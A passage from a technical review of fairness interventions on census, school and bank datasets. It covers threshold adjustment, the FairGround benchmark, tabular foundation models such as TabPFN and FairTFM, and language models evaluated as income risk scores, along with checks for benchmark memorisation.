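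Gradient boosting does not learn from shuffled batches in this way, so the finding is more relevant to ABCFair than to the studies that use trees. Threshold adjustment is partly protected because it sets the cut-offs after training and can correct whatever gap that run produced. But it can add its own randomness. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, found that Fairlearn's implementation gave different results in otherwise identical runs. For some people, the tool chooses at random between cut-offs, using a separate random seed that users can easily leave unset.

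### The need for group data when deciding

Threshold adjustment requires knowing each person's group when making a decision. Hsu, Chen and colleagues, most of them at LinkedIn, explain in *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (2023) why this is a serious obstacle for companies. The law on collecting and using such data is unclear, collecting it can harm the people concerned, and companies that have it often restrict who may use it. They rank methods from most to least desirable by whether they need group data never, only for validation, also for training, or also for prediction. Post-processing methods such as threshold adjustment do rate well on engineering effort, though, because a team can add them to an existing model without retraining it.

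They also measured how much group data helps, using ten datasets, six of which are census tasks. Their criterion was calibration, which requires a score to mean the same thing in every group, and they compared methods by their worst-calibrated group. With gradient boosting, methods that used group data at prediction time did best on seven of the ten datasets. Methods without any group data did not consistently beat a model tuned only for accuracy. A new method that uses group data only in training was a good compromise for neural networks, but less so for gradient boosting. Chouldechova showed that calibration can conflict with equal error rates, so these results do not carry over directly to equalized odds.

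Some methods try to avoid this requirement. *CAFP* (2026) queries a trained model twice for each person, apparently once with each value of the sensitive attribute, and averages the answers, so nobody has to know the true value. Averaging removes the attribute's direct influence, but not that of proxies such as occupation, and it doesn't force the groups' error rates to match.

FairGBM and the reductions method need the attribute only in training, which is their clearest advantage. The comparison by Cruz and Hardt gives little evidence of how much accuracy is lost when the attribute is unavailable at prediction time, because race is one of the features of ACSIncome and the trained models could generally use it. A model without access to the attribute has to close the gap through proxies. With a gap between men and women, for example, it might favour people in jobs that mostly women do, which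 helps the men in those jobs but not women in other jobs.

### Different cut-offs for different groups

A second complaint is that two people with the same score can get different decisions. In the example, lowering model A's cut-off for women flags 105 more women, of whom 35 are truly positive. Their average chance of being positive is one in three, and a man with the same chance is not flagged. When the decision is about a loan or a job, this is openly unequal treatment by sex.

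Methods that act during training can produce the same inequality less visibly, because a model that has the sensitive attribute as a feature can learn to score one group more generously. Hsu and colleagues see the visibility of cut-offs as an advantage, because a company can show a few cut-offs to its lawyers and users more easily than it can explain a penalty inside a training algorithm. They also cite earlier work in which interventions during and after training aimed for the same fairness criterion but gave different predictions for the same individuals.

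Neither point shows that anyone should equalize error rates, and Cruz and Hardt say their work does not address that question. They note that some researchers would use error rates only to diagnose problems, and that others reject the goal entirely. Their result is that if the aim is equal error rates, the simplest method is the best one they found.

Threshold adjustment is also the best method only when measured against the recorded labels. Defrance and colleagues used a dataset of pupils that has both biased labels and real results. They trained models on the biased labels and found that the methods with the best trade-off on those labels did worse on the real results. The argument for threshold adjustment depends on the recorded label being worth predicting. If it isn't, even a score that predicts it perfectly is the wrong starting point.

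### Small tables and weak models

The conjecture depends on nearly ideal scores, which are more likely with large tables and strong tree models. The smallest census task has more than 600,000 rows. On MEPS, which has 23,380 training rows, threshold adjustment still matched the other methods, but the confidence intervals were too wide to rule out a moderate disadvantage. Cruz and Hardt say that scores from smaller datasets may be further from ideal, and they did not test images or text.

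Narla applied Fairlearn's threshold adjustment to eight evaluations, including ACSIncome-style data by race and the 395 pupils in the mathematics file by sex. Narla first set the cut-offs on the same rows used to train the model. Where the plain model had a demographic parity difference above 20 points, the adjustment reduced it in 9 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. Where the difference was below 5 points, the adjustment made it worse in 3 of 4. In all five failures above 20 points, the adjustment did reduce the difference when Narla either left out very small groups or set the cut-offs on separate data.

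Both remedies fit the theory. A flexible model such as a random forest partly memorises its training rows, so its scores for those people are too confident, and cut-offs that balance the groups in the training data will not balance them for new people. In a group of a few dozen, the best cut-off depends mostly on chance. When the original gap is close to zero, adjusting the cut-offs adds this noise for little gain. Cruz and Hardt avoided the problem by setting cut-offs on a validation set of 20% of each census table. The same share of the Portuguese file would be about 130 pupils, with only about ten failing pupils of each sex.

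Angelozzi and Arcolezi trained models on synthetic records generated with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to limit what anyone can infer about a single person. Post-processing remained reliable for demographic parity and equal opportunity, while methods that change the data or the training were more fragile. To check whether post-processing did better only because it could set its cut-offs on real held-out records, they repeated those experiments with privacy-protected data for that step too.

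## Comparing fairness methods across many datasets

Most of the evidence in favour of threshold adjustment comes from the census tasks, which all use the same survey, so the ranking of methods may not hold for school or bank data. Simson and colleagues tested whether it holds elsewhere by running seven methods on every table in FairGround, the corpus they released in 2025.

### What FairGround contains

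FairGround has 44 tables, each with between 118 and 3.2 million rows, and counts each version of a dataset separately. Bank Marketing appears four times, once for each file, and Student Performance, ACSIncome and ACSEmployment appear twice each, so these four datasets make up ten of the 44 tables. Counting all versions of a dataset as one source, and all of folktables as one, leaves about 22 sources. An average over all tables therefore gives extra weight to datasets with many versions.

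Simson and colleagues report that nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States, but their counts by country add up to 47, three more than the 44 datasets in the corpus. Of the 44 listed, 25 are American (57%), ten of them from folktables. Portugal is second with six, all versions of Bank Marketing or Student Performance.

A scenario is one table paired with one sensitive attribute or a combination of them. For a table with sex and age, the researchers test sex, age, and the two together. For tables with four or more sensitive attributes, they test each one only on its own. This gives 136 scenarios.

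### The default settings

Some of the seven methods accept only numbers and two groups, so the experiment uses the package's defaults for converting each table:

- **Groups.** The package merges the values of a sensitive attribute into a majority and a minority. If a scenario has several attributes, it first combines them into one.
- **Missing values.** It fills gaps in numerical columns with the median and gaps in categorical columns with a placeholder, so no rows are lost.
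- **Label.** "Yes" is the value that the annotators judged desirable for the people affected, if they recorded one.
- **Categories.** Each category becomes its own yes-or-no column. A column with more than 200 categories keeps the common ones and merges the rest.

These choices affect the four datasets differently. Filling in missing values keeps the quarter of the newer Bank Marketing file that deleting incomplete rows would remove. In ACSIncome, the cap would merge many rare occupations if the package treats the occupation codes as categories. The package also merges race into two groups, White people and everyone else, which can hide gaps, as in the ACSIncome example. Users can change each of these settings, which the developers present as a transparent starting point because no single choice suits every use.

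### The delta score

The seven methods include four that appeared in earlier sections: learning fair representations, grid search, the meta-algorithm that Legast and colleagues tested on the Portuguese pupils, and threshold adjustment. The other three are:

- **Disparate impact remover**, which shifts the values of each feature until the groups have similar distributions.
- **Adversarial debiasing**, which trains a model against a second one that tries to guess the group from the first one's predictions.
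- **GerryFair**, which penalises unfairness to many overlapping subgroups during training.

Together with a plain logistic regression, this makes eight models per scenario. Simson and colleagues trained each on five random splits, which gives 136 × 8 × 5 = 5,440 models.

Scores from different datasets are hard to compare directly, so the researchers subtract the score of the plain logistic regression:

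$$\Delta = \text{score with the method} - \text{score of the plain model}$$

The paper's example uses Bank Marketing, with age as the sensitive attribute, one split and the equalized odds difference as the fairness measure. With invented numbers, if the gap is 0.10 for the plain model and 0.07 after adversarial debiasing, the delta is the second value minus the first, or −0.03. A negative delta is an improvement when the measure is a gap, but a loss when it is a measure of performance. The performance measures are the F1 score and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. A constant predictor has a balanced accuracy of 50% on any dataset.

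The formula printed for the equalized odds difference includes only the gap in true positive rates, which is the equal opportunity difference. A method that closed this gap while widening the gap in false positive rates would still look successful by this measure.

### What the 5,440 models showed

Many interventions had almost no effect, changing a score by 0.01 or less. When the effect was larger, fairness usually improved and performance fell. Learning fair representations, grid search and adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but their ranks varied a lot between scenarios, and no method was consistently best. Learning fair representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

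The 0.01 limit corresponds to far fewer changed predictions in a small table than in a large one. Among the Portuguese pupils, one changed prediction can move a group's rate by several points. In the national ACSIncome table, a 1-point change for women with high incomes involves hundreds of people. When most deltas are this small, much of the ranking can also be due to chance.

This seems to conflict with Cruz and Hardt's result on the census tasks, but the two studies made different comparisons. Cruz and Hardt used unprocessing to separate the quality of a model's scores from the effect of its cut-offs. FairGround applies its pre-processing and post-processing methods to a logistic regression and compares models without unprocessing them, so a delta for adversarial debiasing includes the effect of switching to a different kind of model.

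It is also unclear which post-processing method FairGround tested. The text describes the group-specific thresholds of Hardt and colleagues, but an appendix table lists the method as "CalibratedEqOdds". In AIF360, which supplied the implementations, that name refers to a separate method designed to keep scores calibrated within each group. If the table is right, the experiment did not include threshold adjustment.

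Although conventional methods are unstable, *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that they consistently outperformed methods that prompt a large language model.

### Why proxies predict a method's effect

Simson and colleagues then looked for properties of a dataset that predict how much each method changes the gap. For each method, they trained a random forest using only computed properties of the scenarios, such as the number of rows and the difference in base rates. For the equalized odds difference, the most important property on average was how well the other columns predict the sensitive attribute. The difference in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others.

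They measure this with the "sensitive AUC", the AUC of a random forest that predicts the sensitive attribute from the remaining columns.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this to matter. A model's predictions can themselves serve as a guess at the group. The model in the running example flags 40% of men and 20% of women. Someone who guessed "man" for every flagged person would be right about 40% of the men and wrong about 20% of the women, an AUC of (1 + 0.4 − 0.2)/2 = 0.60. If the model did not use sex as a feature, the other columns must therefore reveal sex with an AUC of at least 0.60. Turned around, this limits the gap. If $S$ is the best AUC that anyone can reach from the other columns, then for any model without the sensitive attribute

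$$\text{demographic parity difference} \le 2S - 1$$

With $S = 0.55$, the gap can be at most 10 points, and with $S = 0.5$ it must be zero. If a dataset has no proxies, a fairness method has no gap to close on this measure. Methods that lack group data at decision time can close a gap only by using proxies. For equal opportunity, the same limit applies among people whose true label is positive, so the AUC for the whole table is only a rough guide.

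The importance scores do not show whether strong proxies make a method work better or worse. The 136 scenarios are also not independent, since several often come from the same table.

### Choosing a small collection of datasets

Few researchers can test a new method on 136 scenarios, so Simson and colleagues select smaller collections in which the methods behave as differently as possible. They compare two scenarios by the rank correlation of their delta scores. It is 1 if the scores are in the same order in both scenarios and −1 if the order is reversed. Two scenarios with a correlation near 1 mostly repeat each other. The selection has three steps:

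1. Start with the scenario that has the lowest average correlation with all the others.
2. Add the scenario with the lowest average correlation with those already chosen, and remove the other scenarios from the same table.
3. Stop after five scenarios, or when no remaining scenario has an average correlation below zero.

The researchers did this for the whole corpus, for tables with open licences, and with a limit of one table per country. The four datasets appear as follows:

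| Collection | Scenarios | ACSIncome | ACSEmployment | Student Performance | Bank Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus, small | 5 | | By race | | |
| Whole corpus, large | 22 | By race | By race | | |
| Open licences, small | 5 | | | | By age and marital status |
| Open licences, large | 16 | By race | By race | Mathematics, by sex and age | By age and marital status |
| One per country, small | 5 | | | | |
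| One per country, large | 6 | | | Mathematics, by sex | |

The Bank Marketing entries use the smallest of the older files, with 4,521 rows. The census tasks use only race as the sensitive attribute, so comparing men and women on them requires setting up a separate scenario. ACSPublicCoverage, the task about public health insurance, is the first choice in all three groups of collections.

The method assumes that low correlation means a more informative set of tests, but part of the low correlation may be noise. The second table chosen in each case has data on heart disease from 303 people, and with so few rows, chance alone can change how the methods rank. But ACSPublicCoverage has over a million rows, so noise cannot explain every choice.

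The evidence supports testing on varied datasets more strongly than it supports using any particular collection. Three of the seven methods never come first on either fairness measure on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, but every method comes first at least once across the whole corpus. Legast and colleagues likewise found that one method's results depended on the dataset.

Simson and colleagues call their results illustrative and warn against treating them as a definitive ranking. They add that benchmarks can oversimplify social problems, that no metric fully captures fairness, and that the corpus still lacks geographic and demographic variety.

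### How papers handle the same data

FairGround's published defaults respond to a problem that its developers had measured a year earlier. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Documentation Debt*, had already surveyed poorly documented fairness datasets. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined how 142 papers used such data, counting each use of a dataset in a paper as one experiment, 280 in all. Of the 262 experiments with a prediction task:

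- 41 (16%) did not give enough information to identify the label.
- 23 (9%) did not give enough to identify the sensitive attributes.
- 132 (50%) left the features unclear, including 34 where an expert could make a reasonable guess.

Only 39% of the 280 experiments had published code.

Papers often dropped small groups or merged them with others. COMPAS records six racial categories, and 59 papers explained how they handled them. Of these, 38 dropped some groups, 20 merged groups, and one kept the data unchanged. In 53 papers, only two groups remained. Good documentation does not prevent every error. Ten of the 22 papers on German Credit used the applicants' sex, which the data do not contain.

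Simson, Fabris and Kern used Bank Marketing to measure how much such choices affect results. Nine papers had used the dataset in seven versions, which differed in the file, the sensitive attribute and the age cut-off. The researchers trained 13 models on each version, averaged the scores over ten splits, and ranked the models by F1 score and by fairness. The average rank correlation between versions was 0.75 for the F1 score and 0.04 for the equalized odds difference. One model ranked second for fairness in one version and second to last in another. The rankings were also unstable when the researchers repeated the test with a set of methods that mostly aim at fairness.

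A stable F1 ranking is expected, because every version has the same label and overlapping clients. The fairness ranking changes partly because the versions compare different groups. A model can treat married and unmarried buyers alike but miss many young buyers. Chance probably contributes too, since few buyers are under 25. The rankings by demographic parity were more stable, which the researchers attribute to sample size. Selection rates are calculated from every client in the test set, and true positive rates only from the buyers.

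Adult was still the most popular dataset in fairness papers at two major conferences in 2023. It was used 13 times, compared with 10 for folktables, three for Bank Marketing and two for Student Performance.

### One paper, two states

*A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* uses all four datasets and has several of these problems. It trains a neural network to turn the original columns into features that help predict the label but reveal little about the sensitive attribute. To check how much the features reveal, the researchers train a second network to guess the attribute from the first network's last layer.

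On Student Performance, the second network's accuracy at guessing sex fell from 71.2% with a standard network's features to 48.9% with the new ones, no better than random guessing. For marital status in Bank Marketing, it fell from 70.9% to 63.8%, where always answering "married" is right about 60% of the time. On ACSIncome it fell from 66.0% to 52.7%, while accuracy at predicting income rose slightly, from 81.3% to 83.0%.

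It is hard to tell which people these numbers describe:

| Dataset | Rows in the summary table | Description in the text |
|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome and ACSEmployment | 1,664,500 and 3,236,107, the national totals | Alabama in 2018 in the introduction to both tasks, California in 2018 under ACSIncome |
| Bank Marketing | 41,188, with 20 inputs | 45,211, with 16 inputs |
| Student Performance | 395 | 649 |

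The racial shares in the text match California, whose ACSIncome table is about an eighth the size of the national one. Another table lists the columns that the method discards on each census task. Its two rows seem to be swapped, because it lists occupation under ACSEmployment and citizenship under ACSIncome, and neither task has the column listed for it. The Student Performance label is a final grade of at least 12, although the pass mark is 10, so accuracy on this label is not comparable with accuracy on predicting a pass.

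The method may still work as described. The drop for sex in Student Performance is large, although a tenth of the 395 pupils makes a test set of only about 40, so an accuracy of 71% has a margin of error of about 14 points. But nobody can reproduce the ACSIncome result without guessing which state's data it used.

### Moving unfairness from one measure to another

Even with consistent data, a smaller gap on one measure can mean a larger gap on another. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Hadi Elzayn and Jacob Goldin give an equation for this trade. It applies to any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, even if it is not calibrated within each group. With a yes-or-no label and two groups, the equation is

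$$\delta_B + \delta_C = \text{MSE} \times \big(P(A=1 \mid Y=1) - P(A=1 \mid Y=0)\big)$$

The first term, $\delta_B$, adds up the gaps in average score between groups among people with the same true label. The second, $\delta_C$, adds up the gaps in the share of truly positive people among those with the same score. Both sums give more weight to labels or scores that many people share and where both groups are well represented. MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between the score and the label. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. Unless this budget is zero, the two kinds of gap cannot both be zero, as Kleinberg and colleagues showed.

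In the example with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the model gives only yes-or-no answers, so each person's score is the share of truly positive people among those with the same answer, which is 75% for flagged people and 14.3% for the rest. The mean squared error is 0.142. Women are 38.5% of the truly positive people and 55.6% of the others, a difference of 17.1 points, so the budget is 0.142 × 0.171, or 0.024. The table omits the minus sign, which is the same throughout.

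| | Gaps among people with the same label | Gaps among people with the same prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.024 |
| After randomly changing some decisions to reach equalized odds | 0 | 0.028 | 0.028 |

The repair removes the gaps in error rates but quadruples the gaps in what a prediction means. The total grows by about a sixth because the repaired predictions are less accurate.

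Elzayn and Goldin checked the equation on COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing. They first trained four kinds of model with more and more features. The total followed the equation closely and shrank as the models improved. They then applied the reductions method with five different constraints, several methods from AIF360, and a logistic regression with a penalty on $\delta_B$. Methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase the other and often lowered accuracy, which raised the total.

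The equation is a theorem, so these experiments mainly show that one can estimate its terms from a few thousand rows. In practice, it means that only better prediction can shrink the total when the base rates are fixed. This fits Cruz and Hardt's finding that some fairness methods helped on the census tasks by producing better scores.

But the total can be a poor summary of harm. Gaps in opposite directions cancel, so the total can be near zero even when the gaps are large. The weights also give small groups little effect on the total. On Bank Marketing, where the paper splits clients at age 25, young clients make up about 5% of buyers and 2.5% of non-buyers, so the budget cannot exceed about 0.003 even for a model that misses every young buyer. That is an eighth of the total in the example.

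Moving unfairness from one measure to another can also be a reasonable aim. A school that offers remedial classes may care much more about overlooking failing pupils of one sex than about whether a "fail" prediction is equally reliable for both sexes. It still needs to measure both. FairGround's two fairness measures, the gaps in true positive rates and in selection rates, do not show whether a positive prediction is equally reliable for each group.

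## Testing pretrained tabular and language models on the census tasks

Almost every model in the earlier sections learned its task from the training rows of the dataset it was tested on. Tabular foundation models learn mostly from many other tables beforehand, and language models learn mostly from text. Both can predict income or employment from census records without further training. This changes the stages at which a fairness method can be applied, and it raises the question of whether the pretraining data included the benchmark.

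### How a tabular foundation model predicts

TabPFN, which first appeared in 2022, learned from synthetic tables. A program draws a random network of causes and effects, calculates columns of numbers from it and picks one column as the label. The model receives some rows with labels and some without, predicts the missing labels and adjusts its weights. After training on a very large number of such tables, the weights stay fixed.

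To use the model on ACSIncome, the task of predicting who earns more than $50,000, a researcher passes it labelled census rows, called the context, together with the people to classify. In TabPFN-3, a 2026 version that Kim and colleagues studied, the last step is a weighted vote. The model gives each context row $i$ a weight $\alpha_i(x)$ that depends on the new person $x$. The weights sum to 1, and

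$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sum_{i:\,y_i = 1} \alpha_i(x)$$

If three context rows have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the people in the first two rows earn more than $50,000, the score is 0.8.

Fairness methods that change training cannot be applied when a pretrained model is used without training on the new dataset. A fairness constraint has to be added during pretraining, before anyone knows the task, or during later fine-tuning. Users can still choose or alter the context rows, which corresponds to pre-processing, and they can adjust the decision threshold because the model returns a score.

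### Changing the context

Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, tested pretrained tabular models on the five folktables tasks, using 2018 data from Alabama and comparing men with women. They also used a diabetes dataset grouped by race, German Credit grouped by age, and CelebA, a table of celebrities' facial attributes, grouped by sex. Most results are for TabPFNv2, which accepts up to 10,000 context rows. They also tested TabICL, which accepts up to 500,000, and TabDPT, which was pretrained on real tables.

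The study compared randomly chosen context rows with three interventions: choosing equal numbers of men and women, applying the correlation remover, and using a new method that keeps only the rows of people whose sex is hard to predict. The table gives results for TabPFNv2, with gaps in percentage points.

| Context | ACSIncome: accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | ACSEmployment: accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
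|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rows | 80.8% | 14.2 | 5.9 | 82.2% | 1.1 | 8.2 |
| Equal numbers | 81.0% | 14.1 | 5.8 | 82.1% | 1.1 | 8.2 |
| Correlation remover | 81.4% | 26.8 | 27.4 | 82.4% | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Sex hard to predict | 80.1% | 8.9 | 3.6 | 81.7% | 0.8 | 7.0 |

The paper's formula for equalized odds adds the true positive and false positive gaps, but the reported numbers match the larger of the two. For the correlation remover on ACSIncome, the equalized odds and equal opportunity values are identical, which the formula would allow only if the false positive gap were exactly zero.

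Using equal numbers of men and women changed almost nothing. The correlation remover nearly doubled the demographic parity gap on ACSIncome because it made each person's sex identifiable from the other columns. It subtracts a multiple of the sex variable from every column so that men and women have the same average. If men are 52% of the rows and work 4.6 hours a week more than women on average, a man's 40 hours become 37.792 and a woman's become 42.392. The survey records whole hours, so every man's value now ends in .792 and every woman's in .392. A linear model cannot use those decimals, but TabPFN can. Its accuracy at predicting sex from the other columns rose from 77.2% to 100% on ACSIncome, and from 64.0% to 100% on ACSEmployment, the task of predicting who is at work.

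When the researchers altered only the context rows and not the new people's rows, accuracy in predicting sex fell to about 54% on ACSIncome and the fairness gaps shrank. This version also does not require knowing a new person's sex.

The third method trains a classifier on a separate fifth of the data to predict sex. A calibration step then sets a tolerance $\tau$. The method treats "man" as possible for a person if the predicted probability of being a man is within $\tau$ of 1, and "woman" as possible if it is within $\tau$ of 0. With a tolerance of 0.8, both are possible for someone with a predicted probability of 0.7, so the method keeps that person in the context. Only "man" is possible for someone at 0.95, so the method drops that person. The paper describes a smaller $\epsilon$, the method's main setting, as dropping more people, but by its formulas a smaller $\epsilon$ raises the tolerance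 and keeps more, so anyone who reuses the method should check this setting.

This method cut the gap on ACSIncome by more than a third and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. It did worse on ACSPublicCoverage, where there was little to correct. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points there, and the equal opportunity gap grew from 5.1 to 7.8 points. Kenfack and colleagues left post-processing to future work, so the study has no results for threshold adjustment, the method that did best in the earlier comparisons on census data.

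### Do better models have smaller gaps?

Liu (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, found that TabPFN was more accurate than the baselines but improved fairness only moderately and inconsistently. The improvements were weakest when the chance that a row is missing from the data depends on the missing values themselves.

Kim and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each combination of a sensitive attribute and a label, such as women with high incomes, and reported the lowest figure. For ACSIncome in three states, this worst-group accuracy averaged 66.1% for boosted trees and 66.8% for TabPFN-3. On Bank Marketing, it was 33.9% for boosted trees and 43.0% for TabPFN-3. The worst group there is very probably a group of buyers, since most models rarely predict "yes".

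They then retrained 8,320 of TabPFN-3's parameters, or 0.016%, to improve performance on the worst-performing of the groups that the method finds by clustering. Worst-group accuracy rose to 71.1% on ACSIncome and 80.1% on Bank Marketing, but in Massachusetts it fell from 77.0% to 70.9%. Much of the gain on Bank Marketing probably comes from predicting "yes" more often, which a lower cut-off could do without retraining.

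### Building fairness into pretraining

Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, moved the intervention to the pretraining stage. Their model, FairTFM, learned from 300,000 invented tables, each with 150 rows and six features. For each table, the procedure does the following:

1. It removes one column at random, treats it as the sensitive attribute and, if the column is numerical, cuts it into groups.
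2. It gives the model context rows with their labels and groups, and further rows with both hidden.
3. One part of the model predicts the hidden label, and another predicts the hidden group.
4. The weights of the second part change so that it predicts the group better, while the shared part of the model changes in the opposite direction, so that its internal representation reveals less about the group.

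The training loss is

$$L = \text{CE}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \cdot \text{CE}(\hat{s}, s)$$

where CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error, $y$ is the label, $s$ is the group, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on hiding the group. In step 4, the procedure reverses the sign of the second term's gradient before it reaches the shared part. Because any column can be the sensitive one, the model learns to hide whichever attribute the context marks. A bank could mark sex as sensitive in its own context rows and would not need to know a new client's sex.

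The main test has 120 tasks, which combine the five folktables tasks with three sensitive attributes (sex, age and race) and eight states chosen to cover a range of fairness gaps. Each task has 3,500 to 12,000 rows, with a fifth of them held out for testing. Some of the gaps are therefore very uncertain, such as those by race in Maine, which has few Black residents. Splitting age at 25 also leaves few young people with high incomes for the equal opportunity measure.

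A further 12 tasks come from six other datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, hospital records of diabetes patients, law school records and CelebA. They check whether the results depend on some feature of the census data, since all 120 main tasks come from one survey in one year. Adult, which accounts for three of the 12, is a weaker check than the others because it is also American census data and has nearly the same label as ACSIncome.

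| Model | Census tasks: accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Other tasks: accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 77.0% | 12.1 | 14.5 | 79.3% | 9.7 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 74.4% | 11.6 | 14.4 | 78.0% | 10.0 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 | 13.4 | 78.4% | 9.9 |
| FairPFN | 69.0% | 4.3 | 7.8 | 73.7% | 4.5 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 | 9.8 | 75.2% | 4.9 |
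| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 | 7.2 | 70.8% | 1.1 |

FairPFN is an earlier model whose pretraining aims for a causal criterion: a prediction should not change if the person's sensitive attribute had been different.

The paper reports a relative accuracy loss of 2% to 11% for FairTFM. The 2% figure comes from the comparison with boosted trees at default settings. Compared with TabPFN-2.5, FairTFM loses 4.1 percentage points of accuracy at λ = 0.7 and 8.2 at λ = 25.

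The comparison does not include the constant predictor, which gives everyone the most common label. On the five national tasks, it is right about 64% of the time on average, so FairTFM at λ = 25 loses well over half of TabPFN-2.5's accuracy gain over it. A user can also shrink the gaps by following TabPFN-2.5 for a random 68% of people and giving everyone else the most common label. Accuracy is then about 0.68 × 77 + 0.32 × 64, or 72.8%, and every gap shrinks to 68% of its size. The demographic parity gap becomes 8.2 points and the equalized odds gap 9.9, almost the same as for FairTFM at λ = 0.7. If the share of people given TabPFN-2.5's prediction is lowered to match the accuracy of FairTFM at λ = 25, this random rule has smaller gaps than FairTFM on both measures but a larger one on equal opportunity. These comparisons are rough because the 64% is a national figure and the tasks use eight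 states. FairTFM ranks people better, with an AUC of 75.4% against about 64% for the random rule, but it is hardly better for making yes-or-no decisions.

FairTFM's small network is part of the reason. On ten tasks, the researchers compared FairTFM with a network of the same design pretrained without the fairness parts. At λ = 0.7 the two had similar accuracy and FairTFM had smaller gaps throughout, so the method does have an effect. The researchers expect a larger network to have a better trade-off, but they have not built one yet.

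On the 12 other tasks, the pattern is the same and the gaps are even smaller. These accuracies are harder to interpret because several of the datasets are unbalanced. For example, only about 11% of the hospital stays led to a readmission within 30 days.

The paper also compares FairTFM with the reductions method applied to boosted trees. On ACSIncome in Alabama, FairTFM was competitive for sex and race, while the reductions method did better for age on both error-rate measures. On the 12 other tasks, FairTFM had smaller gaps but lower accuracy. The reductions method's results on those tasks hardly changed as its tolerance rose from 0.01 to 0.90. A tolerance of 0.90 permits almost any gap, so the constraint probably had little effect, and the comparison on those tasks is weak evidence against the method. Neither comparison includes threshold adjustment on TabPFN's scores. FairTFM's clearest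 advantage is convenience, since one model serves every task, while the reductions method needed a new training run for each task and setting.

### Census records as questions for language models

Language models can make the same predictions from a written description of a person. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, released folktexts, a package that turns the folktables tasks into questions. Each prompt says that the data describe a respondent to a 2018 survey of US residents, lists the person's features in short sentences and ends with a question based on the census questionnaire. For ACSIncome, the model chooses between an income below $50,000 and one above it. If $P(A)$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer "above" and $P(B)$ the probability of the other answer, the score is

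$$r = \frac{P(A)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

The package averages the scores over both orders of the answers, because language models tend to favour certain positions. In a second format, the prompt asks for the probability as a number.

The researchers tested 17 models on 160,000 people, without giving the models any labelled examples. They trained the two conventional models on 1.5 million other people. Calibration error is the average distance between a score and the actual share of "yes" labels among people with similar scores.

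| Model | AUC | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.90 | 0.00 | 82% |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.03 | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, multiple choice | 0.85 | 0.24 | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked for a number | 0.83 | 0.05 | 78% |
| Llama 3 70B before instruction tuning, multiple choice | 0.86 | 0.20 | 70% |
| Llama 3 70B after instruction tuning, multiple choice | 0.86 | 0.27 | 69% |
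| Gemma 7B after instruction tuning, multiple choice | 0.84 | 0.61 | 37% |

Most of the language models ranked people better than logistic regression did, but their scores were poor estimates of probability. Before instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the scores clustered around 0.5. Afterwards, many were close to 0 or 1, even when the prompt included only a person's race and place of birth. Gemma ranked people well but gave nearly everyone a score above 0.5, so its accuracy is about equal to the share of people with high incomes. A few labelled rows would be enough to choose a better cut-off.

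Calibration errors can also differ by group. Two of the 17 models, the instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B, gave Black people scores that were on average 0.17 and 0.13 lower, respectively, than those of Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. With a single cut-off, a Black person would need a better chance of a high income than an Asian person to get a "yes". The other models had smaller differences, and some without instruction tuning erred in the opposite direction.

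These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their results are not a guide to current models. Later work suggests that the kind of error depends on the model and the task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B on 31 datasets and again found poor calibration, but the predicted probabilities were often consistently too high or too low rather than too extreme. Predictions near 0 or 1 were still more often right, so a user could act on those and leave the other cases to people.

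*Monoculture or Multiplicity* compared 50 language models on six prediction tasks, using four versions of the prompt, to see whether if one model rejected a person, all the others would too. The models made similar predictions but rarely all rejected the same person, and changing only the prompt changed some predictions. An audit of one model with one prompt may therefore not apply to the next version of the same system.

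### Has the model seen the benchmark before?

A language model that has memorised a dataset can score well on it without being able to predict new cases. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for memorisation in *Elephants Never Forget*. They gave a model the first rows of a data file, or several rows from a random place in it, and asked for the next rows word for word. Since the values vary from row to row, a model that reproduces them consistently must have seen them before.

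Both models could continue the first rows of Adult, which are common in public notebooks, but not random rows. Neither reproduced any of an ACSIncome table that the researchers built from the 2022 survey. This does not rule out memorisation of the standard benchmark, because folktexts uses records from 2018. The folktables package assembles its tables on the user's computer, so finished rows are less likely to be in training text, but Fairlearn has a public copy of the 2018 table. Student Performance and Bank Marketing are more likely to be in training text, since both have been downloadable as fixed files for more than a decade. The study did not test them, but anyone can do so with its package, tabmemcheck. A negative result would prove little, because a model may have memorised rows that the prompts fail to bring out.

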